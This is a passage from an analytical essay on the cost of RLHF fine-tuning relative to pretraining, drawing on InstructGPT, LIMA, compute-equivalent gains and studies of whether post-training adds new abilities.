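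The time-to-deployment tax is the time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. Most steps, from collecting prompts to the final evaluation, need some debugging. The process took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the post it took about three months, because OpenAI could reuse much of its data and code. OpenAI didn't lose nine months of sales, because it was selling access to ordinary GPT-3 in the meantime, but a firm that refused to release an unaligned model would lose sales during the delay.

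### Experiments before the final run

Researchers have to find settings that work before a final run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, estimates that developing a recipe for post-training (all training after pretraining) can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs. The team behind Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models before it had the final one.

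Even a team with a finished recipe has to repeat runs. The team that trained Olmo 3, another open model, tried four learning rates (how far each update shifts the parameters) in the supervised stage of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Each trial used 256 processors for 36 hours, so the four together took roughly 37,000 processor-hours, four times as many as a single run. Evaluating and combining the results took another half day. Reinforcement learning then ran for about five days, at least one of which the team lost to technical instability.

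The top of Lambert's range cannot apply to InstructGPT. Ten times the compute of its final runs would be 18% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, and a hundred times would be almost double what GPT-3 used. But the InstructGPT paper reports that the data and all the training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3's training did. Some of the experiments used small models, which need less compute. By the estimate in the previous section, a complete RLHF run on the 1.3-billion-parameter model took less than 1 petaflop/s-day, and a hundred such runs would take about 2.4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

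Pretraining also requires experiments, so a fair comparison has to include them for both pretraining and RLHF. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the shares at two smaller Chinese companies were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Total R&D compute therefore cost these firms roughly four to ten times as much as their final runs.

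### A worked example in dollars

The example below gives prices for the main items. The 20,000 hours, the nine months and the compute ratio come from OpenAI, and the other figures are assumptions.

Pay for labeling varies widely. Fortune (2024) reports that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labeling that helped make ChatGPT less toxic, while Dubois and colleagues paid about ten times that. InstructGPT's labelers lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, so the example uses $10 to $50 an hour, including vendors' fees. It uses $12 million for GPT-3's final training run and four times that, $48 million, for its whole development. Four is near the low end of the multiples that Denain and Wu's figures imply.

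| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling: 20,000 hours at $10 or $50 | $0.20 million | $1.00 million |
| Staff for nine months: 5 people at $300,000 a year, or 15 at $500,000 | $1.13 million | $5.63 million |
| Final fine-tuning runs: 1.8% of $12 million | $0.21 million | $0.21 million |
| Experiments: one or ten times the final runs | $0.21 million | $2.14 million |
| Total | $1.75 million | $8.98 million |
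| Share of GPT-3's final run | 15% | 75% |
| Share of GPT-3's development | 4% | 19% |

Staff is the largest item in both columns. The 2% figure covers only the final runs, which make up 12% of the low total and 2% of the high total.

The last row is close to Leike's 5–20%, but it only weakly supports his guess because the result depends heavily on what GPT-3 cost. If GPT-3's final run cost $5 million and its development $20 million, fine-tuning comes to between 8% and 38% of the development cost. If they cost $33 million and $132 million, the range is 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning is the smaller expense in all these cases. It is the larger one only when the high bill for fine-tuning is compared with a $5 million final run alone, in which case it costs about 1.5 times as much.

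### Whether the cost grows with the model

Leike argues that most of the development cost does not depend on the size of the model. Labelers need as long to rank answers from a large model as from a small one, and the software is much the same. He thinks that improving the alignment of a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. Leaving out experiments, the cost of fine-tuning as a share of the pretraining run is then:

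share ≈ F / P + s

Here F is the cost of people, P is the cost of the pretraining run, and s is fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute, about 1.8% for InstructGPT. In the worked example, F is between $1.3 million and $6.6 million, or 11% to 55% of a $12 million run. If the same people aligned a model whose pretraining cost $120 million, F would be 1% to 6% of that cost. The compute share would stay the same if the developer kept the same ratio of fine-tuning text to pretraining text.

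In practice, F tends to grow too. Leike says that a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team, and Llama 2 suggests that the number of labels also grows. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for it, according to *Paper Summary* (2023), a set of notes on the company's report. InstructGPT's reward model used about 33,000 rankings, although each ranking supplied several pairs.

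Lambert estimates in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that Meta paid about $8 million for Llama 2's preference data. He first put the price at about $20 million because he overlooked that each prompt led to a conversation of four turns. He expected the whole project to cost $20–45 million, so preference data would make up 18% to 40% of the total. The $8 million would also be eight times the high estimate for all of InstructGPT's labeling. Developers can choose to buy more data than an earlier recipe needed, so the fixed-cost argument is a better guide to the cost of repeating a recipe than to what firms actually spend.

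Some of that money buys data that never reaches a finished model. Preference data is most useful when it compares outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, so it becomes less useful as the model changes. Lambert describes a typical small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer often discards much of the early data because its quality is poor, and a team that isn't ready to use the later batches wastes those too. In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, he puts data costs for fine-tuning at $10 million or more and thinks millions are probably wasted. He still considers human data cheap compared with processors.

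AI judges lower the cost of preference labels. Dubois and colleagues could simulate 1,000 comparisons with language models for $6, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. They also tested the cheaper labels in training. People preferred the supervised model to a fixed OpenAI model in 44% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning raised that to 50% with labels from GPT-4 and to 55% with human labels, so the GPT-4 labels produced about half the gain that human labels did. Lambert says that academic studies find AI preference labels comparable to human ones, but that leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

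Leike's most important caveat is that the same techniques will eventually stop working on more capable models. He expects developers to need infrastructure for AI-assisted evaluation by then, but it was still under development when he wrote. Even if the cost of the current techniques stays fixed while they work, that is little evidence of what their replacement will cost.

### Spending on human data today

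Some recent estimates suggest that human data now costs more than compute. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) adds up the estimated 2024 revenues of major labeling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The total was about 3.1 times the compute cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

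The labeling companies' revenue can include work on other models and for other kinds of customers, while the compute total covers only final runs. If the developers of these models had the same ratios as Denain and Wu's three companies, labeling would have cost 30% to 70% as much as their research compute. Zhu and Kang also estimate that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, but they acknowledge that one fast-growing company, Mercor, accounts for much of the increase.

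Their example of MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, changes similarly when the comparison includes research compute. Training the model took about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 for each human label, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. MiniMax may have paid far less, since another model could have produced the labels. But even $14 million would be a tenth of the $141 million that Denain and Wu report for the company's research compute over a year.

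Compute budgets have since grown very large. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025. Those sales, across all of Scale AI's customers, would equal about 4% of OpenAI's compute budget for the following year, although that budget also covers running models for users. Only part of the spending on human data is a cost of alignment, because developers also buy data to make their models better at mathematics or programming.

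### The pretrained model

Every share in this section applies only once somebody has paid for a base model. OpenAI could reasonably leave that cost out when deciding whether to fine-tune GPT-3, because it had spent the money and could not get it back. Other firms could not download GPT-3, so in 2022 they had to pay for pretraining themselves or find another model. After Meta released Llama 2, many of them could fine-tune a model that Meta had paid for.

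A developer planning its next model, by contrast, can still choose how much to spend on pretraining. In the worked example, $1.75–8.98 million of fine-tuning was useful only because of $48 million of earlier work. If the developer moves money from pretraining to alignment, its base model will probably be less capable. How much it should move depends on how much users lose from the weaker base model, which can't be worked out from the low cost of fine-tuning.

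## What the preference gain is worth in model size

Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. By that measure, fine-tuning improved the small model more than about 130 times as much pretraining compute would have. On a standard test of commonsense, the same fine-tuning was equivalent to almost no extra compute, and it hurt translation as much as a large cut in compute would have. How large a model fine-tuning can replace therefore depends on the measure, and the 130-fold figure comes from labeler preference, which model size affects little.

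### What each step added

Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers most preferred the models trained with PPO, followed by the supervised models, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 without one.

At the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, to that of GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4%, and to the supervised model's in 73%. The results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on them.

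These percentages can't simply be subtracted from one another, since the scale runs out at 100%. The formula that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability also works in reverse, and gives a scale without that limit:

lead in points = ln( preference rate / (1 − preference rate) )

InstructGPT leads GPT-3 by 1.7 points, prompted GPT-3 by 0.9 and the supervised model by 1.0. If these leads are additive, the prompt alone closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The prompt took two hours of work and makes the input longer with every request.

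By the same arithmetic, supervised fine-tuning supplied 0.7 of the 1.7 points gained from training, using 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and 13,000 answers written by labelers. Reinforcement learning supplied the other 1.0, using 60 petaflop/s-days and rankings on 33,000 prompts. Per unit of compute, the supervised step gained almost nine times as much. Most of the reinforcement learning compute went to replayed text, whose effect labelers hardly noticed. Without that text, the supervised step gained less than twice as much per unit of compute, which is a mild fall in returns from one step to the next.

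These shares are rough. They put the prompt slightly ahead of supervised fine-tuning, the reverse of the order Ouyang and colleagues found, though the difference is within the margins of error. Adding two models' leads over a third can also overstate how often labelers prefer one to the other in a direct comparison. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. Labelers preferred these models to the supervised baseline in 30% and 27% of comparisons. Adding the leads predicts that InstructGPT would beat them 87% and 88% of the time, but in direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%.

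The FLAN and T0 models also show that fine-tuning is not enough by itself to produce the gain. Each was trained on close to 900,000 examples, about 70 times the number of prompts in the supervised set, yet labelers did not prefer either model to GPT-3 with a good prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of customers' requests. The datasets may also lack the variety of real requests.

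### From a preference rate to a model size

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for comparing different kinds of improvement. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. To calculate it, a researcher applies the technique to a model trained with compute C, measures the model's performance, and finds the compute C′ at which a model without the technique does equally well. The gain is C′ / C.

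For the GPT-3 family this is nearly the same as a ratio of sizes, because every model trained on 300 billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues tested only three sizes, and the smallest InstructGPT (1.3 billion parameters) beat the largest GPT-3 (175 billion). A base model that matched it would therefore need more than 175 billion parameters, which makes the gain more than 175 / 1.3, or about 130. Finding out how much more would require training a larger GPT-3.

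Davidson and colleagues nevertheless estimate a larger figure from the published chart of preference rates. They find that prompting improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Supervised fine-tuning then improved it more than a further 30-fold increase would have, and RLHF more than another 130-fold increase would have. They multiply the figures for the two fine-tuning steps to get a gain equivalent to a more than 3,900-fold increase in size, although in a footnote to the same estimate they multiply 4 by 130 and get 520.

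Multiplying the steps assumes that preference would keep rising with size at the same rate, far beyond the largest GPT-3 that OpenAI trained. A model 3,900 times the size of the smallest would have about 5 trillion parameters. Davidson and colleagues themselves call the measure overly optimistic in this case, because reinforcement learning trained the model to please labelers, who then graded it. The figure of 130 is better supported because it compares two models that exist.

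The gain from fine-tuning can be expressed as how much larger a base model would have to be to match a fine-tuned one, or as how much smaller a fine-tuned model could be and still match a given base model. The two answers differ if fine-tuning works better at some sizes than at others. The InstructGPT results address only the second comparison, by showing that labelers judged a small fine-tuned model to be an adequate replacement for a large base model. They don't show that the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was as good as a GPT-3 with 23 trillion parameters.

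The second answer may matter more to a firm, because the small InstructGPT takes less than a hundredth as much compute to run as GPT-3. The firm saves that compute on every request, as long as the small model serves its customers as well as GPT-3 would.

### Why the multiple can grow without limit

When researchers have measured only a few model sizes, they often assume that performance rises by a fixed amount, b, with each tenfold increase in compute. A technique that adds Δ to performance then has a compute-equivalent gain of

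gain = 10^(Δ / b)

Suppose fine-tuning adds 40 percentage points to a model's preference rate. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, fine-tuning is worth increasing compute by a factor of 100. If the tenfold increase adds 10 points, the factor is 10,000, and if it adds 5, the factor is 100 million. The fine-tuned model is equally good in all three cases. Each time the gain from a tenfold increase halves, the factor is squared, and if more compute adds nothing, no factor can match the gain from fine-tuning.

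Davidson and colleagues studied a version of the language model PaLM that its developers had fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. They fitted a straight line to its results and estimated a gain of 5 on one set of mathematics problems and 1,700 on a harder set. When the model also wrote many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the estimate for the harder set rose to 1.2 million. They consider some of these figures implausibly high and attribute this to the straight-line assumption.

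Preference for GPT-3's answers comes close to the extreme case. If two hours of work on a prompt raised preference more than a 130-fold increase in size did, then size had little effect. That makes sense, since pretraining makes a larger model better at continuing text but not necessarily at answering requests. The hundredfold comparison is therefore evidence both that fine-tuning helped a lot and that scaling was a poor way to get this improvement. The second point is relevant to OpenAI's argument, because a developer who wants a model that answers requests should not pay for size. But the comparison gives no reason to expect a similar multiple where size does help.

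Some of the automatic tests in the same study show the problem more starkly. One is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. With the standard prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered 31% of them truthfully and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered 28%, so the small model beat one more than a hundred times its size without any fine-tuning. The small InstructGPT scored 30%, above the large GPT-3 but slightly below the small GPT-3 it was trained from. On a stricter count of answers that were both true and informative, the small GPT-3 scored 19%, the small InstructGPT 29% and the large GPT-3 25%.

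Summarizing news articles is a similar case. It is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. The three GPT-3 models scored 0.182, 0.197 and 0.196 in order of size, and the small InstructGPT scored 0.214. No GPT-3 model reaches that score, and the 26-fold increase in compute from the second model to the third brought no improvement, so any multiple calculated from these numbers would be arbitrary. Davidson and colleagues list TruthfulQA and two summarization tests as the language tests with the largest improvements, each with a gain above 130. The two summarization tests probably count as one, because their published results are identical to the third decimal place for every model, which looks like a copying error.

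### Tests on which the small model does not catch up

On other tests, larger GPT-3 models do steadily better, so a gain can be meaningfully expressed as a multiple of model size. These tests include HellaSwag, which tests common sense; DROP, which asks questions that require counting or comparing numbers in a paragraph; and a translation test, which scores English versions of French sentences against a reference. The last two columns below show the compute-equivalent gain, estimated by finding where the fine-tuned model's score falls on a line drawn between the GPT-3 models' scores. A value below 1 is a loss.

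| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion | Gain, small model | Gain, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, no worked examples | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 1.04 | 2.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning the small model was equivalent to 4% more pretraining compute when measured by HellaSwag, and to more than 13,000% more when measured by labelers' preferences. Both models scored worse on the other two tests after fine-tuning. The largest InstructGPT, for example, translates French about as well as a base GPT-3 trained with a tenth of its compute would. Three of the six estimates (the small model's two losses and the large model's gain on HellaSwag) are less certain than the others because they extrapolate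 beyond the model sizes that OpenAI tested.

A customer who switched from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to the small InstructGPT would therefore get answers that labelers liked better, but scores about 30% lower on all three tests. The small model may be the better choice for open-ended writing, but a customer who needs reliable translation would lose most of the benefit of GPT-3's extra size.

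Even a fine-tuned model can need to be large to carry out an instruction. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports how accurately models removed offensive words from a sentence when given feedback on what to remove. An InstructGPT of roughly 1.3 billion parameters scored 2.5%, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 38.5%. The largest InstructGPT scored 35.6%, so fine-tuning didn't help at that size. The small model might well produce a fluent reply to such a request without removing the offensive words.

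Techniques that improve a model with little extra compute often help much more on some tests than on others. Davidson and colleagues surveyed about 14 techniques and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on at least one test, while fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. But the same technique often did little on other tests. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain worth over 20 times the training compute on factual and mathematical questions and no gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Few-shot prompting was worth more than 26 times the training compute on one collection of language tasks and about 2 times on two others.

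Davidson and colleagues took these results from papers in which researchers introduced their own techniques. These researchers have an incentive to choose tests on which their technique does well, and to compare it with a larger model only when the comparison is favorable. Typical gains on tests chosen by someone else are probably lower.

### Giving the larger model the same examples

GPT-3 is a weak baseline in one respect, because OpenAI had never trained it to answer requests. An earlier experiment on summaries used a stronger one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked with about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these summaries, then collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons and used them to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning.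 OpenAI later used much the same method for InstructGPT.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own in 61% of comparisons, and those of a supervised model ten times its size in 43%. Both models had learned to summarize from examples, so the small model's advantage came from the human feedback. This makes the result better evidence for RLHF than the comparison with GPT-3, though the size multiple is much lower, at a little over 10 instead of 130. Both multiples are lower limits and depend on which larger models the researchers tested.

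Part of the advantage came from length, because the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the feedback models' preference rates fell by about 5 points. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the difference between feedback and supervised training. The small model would still be well ahead with 5 points taken off its score, but a size multiple based on raw preference rates treats the advantage from longer summaries as if it came from a more capable model.

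Larger models still performed better after RLHF. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback significantly outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter one, so a developer who could afford both a larger model and RLHF had a reason to pay for both.

### A case for better base models

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley studied another form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and recommended nearly the opposite of what OpenAI had. Developers of free models had begun to train them on answers from ChatGPT, and several claimed that the results were almost as good as ChatGPT. The researchers tested this claim by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of conversations that people had posted online.

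In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it is not a preference rate in the sense used for InstructGPT.

On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model, and on some tests it reduced accuracy. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style without its knowledge, and raters who lacked expertise or time could miss the errors. In one example, the imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the substance completely wrong.

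Fine-tuning on imitation data improved the models' measured ability only where the training examples closely matched the task. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one test, and training on those greatly improved the models' scores on that test.

Gudibande and colleagues varied both the amount of imitation data and the size of the base model, and this comparison is the part of their study most useful for judging OpenAI's argument. Adding imitation data soon stopped raising the ratings and left test scores flat or lower, while moving to larger base models improved both. They concluded that the most effective way to improve free models was to build better base models, by making them larger or improving their pretraining data, and that further imitation was a shortcut that did not work.

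Their results concern the effect of further spending on fine-tuning, which the InstructGPT comparison does not measure. A base model with no fine-tuning gains a great deal from the first small amount, as InstructGPT did and as the imitation models did in raters' judgments. In these experiments, adding more of the same data after that helped very little, and using a better base model helped more. The finding may not fully apply to RLHF, because imitation copies an existing model's answers, whereas human feedback can correct a model's own mistakes. Anthropic's researchers found that fresh feedback on their latest models continued to help. A developer who cites the hundredfold gain as a reason to spend more on fine-tuning would need similar evidence that more feedback helps a model that has already had a first round.

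## Why so little training changed so much

In its January 2022 post, OpenAI says that so little training had a large effect because GPT-3 already had most of the abilities involved. OpenAI says that fine-tuning "unlocks" these abilities, which were difficult to bring out with prompts alone. It reasons that fine-tuning can teach a model only a limited amount of new ability because the procedure uses under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

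If that is right, fine-tuning took little compute because OpenAI had already used far more on pretraining. Later research supports this explanation fairly well for style and the habit of answering requests, but less well for skills such as mathematics.

### How much people could have taught GPT-3

The amount of information that labelers supplied is a better guide to how much the model learned than the share of compute, especially since most of the fine-tuning compute went to GPT-3's old pretraining text. The labelers' 13,000 written answers came to about half a million tokens, an average of a little over 40 each, while GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens. The rankings contained even less information. There are 362,880 ways to order nine outputs, so one ranking holds about 18 bits, and all 33,000 would fit in a file of less than 100 kilobytes. That is too little to teach a model medicine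 or French grammar, but enough to indicate what kind of answer people like.

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model writes itself, so at first it makes some of the model's existing behaviors more likely. Each update changes which responses the model tends to write, so a long run could move it far from its starting point in small steps. InstructGPT's run was short, and the KL penalty kept it close to the supervised model.

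### A thousand examples, or three

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), a paper by researchers at Meta and several universities, generalized OpenAI's explanation and tested it. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If the hypothesis is correct, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model.

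"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts with answers and used no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant and took the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks. By the counting rule used earlier for InstructGPT, the run took at most 0.14 petaflop/s-days, or under 3% of the compute for InstructGPT's supervised run.

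Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading chatbots of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples. In a separate test on a smaller model, the researchers increased the number of training examples up to 16-fold, and the ratings stayed flat.

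One of LIMA's side experiments is especially good evidence that the ability was already there. None of the 1,000 training examples was a multi-turn conversation, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 tests. Adding 30 sample dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%, and so few dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model how conversation works.

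This approach relies on human effort instead of compute. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that writing and choosing such examples takes considerable mental effort and is hard to scale up, and that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product. Trained on only 13 examples about sensitive requests, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It was less reliable when the harmful intent was implicit, and recommended a drug to a user who described a plan to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog.

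If the abilities are already in the base model, a good enough prompt should bring them out without training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three sample answers in the style of a polite assistant. On 1,000 requests, they compared the answers of base models given this prompt with those of fine-tuned versions. GPT-4 scored most of the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored safety.

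| Base model | Average score with the prompt | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The prompt matched or beat fine-tuning on the two stronger base models and fell short on the weakest. GPT-3's few-shot prompt had closed only about half the gap to InstructGPT, so the prompts or the base models had improved since then, and probably both. Lin and colleagues say fine-tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and models that act as agents.

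"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" examined where fine-tuning changes a model's text by measuring how highly the base model ranked each token in a fine-tuned Llama 2's answers, given the preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot".

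This is good evidence about where the knowledge comes from, but changing a small share of tokens can still change behavior a lot. At each position, the base model was continuing an answer that the fine-tuned model had begun. The first token or two determine whether a reply to a dangerous request begins with "I cannot" or "Here are", and the rest of the reply follows from that opening.

*LIMA* did not specify what counts as a superficial change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes the program drastically shorter. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough for some pretrained models to perform well at mathematics, translation and instruction following. The study also found that reaching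 strong performance often took a program of megabytes to gigabytes after pretraining, but it took less than a kilobyte after post-training. By this measure, pretraining makes an ability available and post-training makes it far easier to use, which is close to what OpenAI meant by "unlocking".

### Skills that keep improving with more data

The evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis is weaker when researchers measure correct answers instead of preferences. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step questions. All three worked at the time for Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the answer.

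Errors of format almost stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors of reasoning kept falling. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b is 5 and a model answers 20% of questions correctly after 100 examples, it would reach about 32% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000. The second tenfold increase adds more percentage points than the first but takes ten times as many new examples, so each example adds about a sixth as much.

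In one comparison, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of school mathematics problems and the second solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the first copy's answers 84% of the time and the second's less than 1%. Fine-tuning can therefore look complete on a preference test after 1,000 examples when most of the available improvement in accuracy is still to come.

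Raghavendra and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can add knowledge. They trained models on 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. The base model then correctly answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that needed a further step. A model that had first been trained to reason in steps correctly answered 81% and 55%. Both results contradict the strict form of the hypothesis, in which post-training adds only style.

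InstructGPT's results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught more than a format. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs, although nearly all the training prompts were in English and few concerned code. When they asked it in French for a story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. They give only examples, with prompts chosen to illustrate the point, and note that the model often answered in English even when the instruction was in another language.

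The labelers had not demonstrated this behavior, so the model seems to have learned a general rule like "do what the request asks". But its knowledge of French and programming must have come almost entirely from pretraining. This kind of generalization matters for the cost of alignment because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, paying people to supervise every task would be too expensive.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

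Since 2025 this debate has moved to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which has grown far beyond the scale of InstructGPT's training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained this way on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The comparison used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

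The number of attempts matters because a model can have an ability it rarely uses. If a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98^128, or 92%. A trained model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others scores 60% on both. The trained model is better when only one attempt is allowed, even though the base model can solve more of the problems in 128 attempts.

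Trained models did better on the first attempt, but base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and often narrow the range of problems it can solve.

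Yue and colleagues also found that six training algorithms all fell well short of what the base model could do in 256 attempts. So even if reinforcement learning only elicits existing abilities, these models still had plenty left to elicit.

Other work suggests that the limit depends on the method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families. The new reasoning came from outside the model, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's solutions expands what a model can do.

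Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question in chess, where they could control all of the model's training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it also strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never produced, along with some wrong ones. "Sharpening" and "discovery" may therefore be two ends of a scale, depending on how rarely the model produced the right answer before reinforcement learning.

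### Pretraining and fine-tuning as complements

Two purchases are complements if having more of one makes the other worth more. A simple formula shows why this matters for OpenAI's comparison:

usefulness = K × e

Suppose a model's usefulness is K × e, where K is what it could do with ideal prompting and e is the share of that an ordinary request brings out. K comes mostly from pretraining, and fine-tuning raises e. With invented numbers, a large base model with K = 100 and e = 0.1 has a usefulness of 10, while a small fine-tuned model with K = 40 and e = 0.6 has a usefulness of 24. The small model is more useful, just as a small InstructGPT model was preferred to a much larger GPT-3.

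The same fine-tuning would add 50 points to the large model but only 20 to the small one, so pretraining raises the value of fine-tuning. The formula also limits what fine-tuning can add, because e can't exceed 1. Once e reaches 0.9, further elicitation can increase usefulness by at most 11%, while doubling K still doubles it. Comparing a fine-tuned small model with an untuned large one shows that e was very low for GPT-3, but is little help in deciding how to spend more money once every model has had some fine-tuning.

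The formula is too simple, since post-training can also raise K, as the mathematics results show, but its main implication still has good support. Raghavendra and colleagues found that better base models stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning data, and that larger ones gained more from additional examples. Anthropic's 2022 experiments also support it, since RLHF lowered small models' test scores but raised those of large models.

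Shen and colleagues measured the relationship most directly. Over the range they tested, the score R after reinforcement learning rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute C spent on it:

R(C) = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C / C₀)

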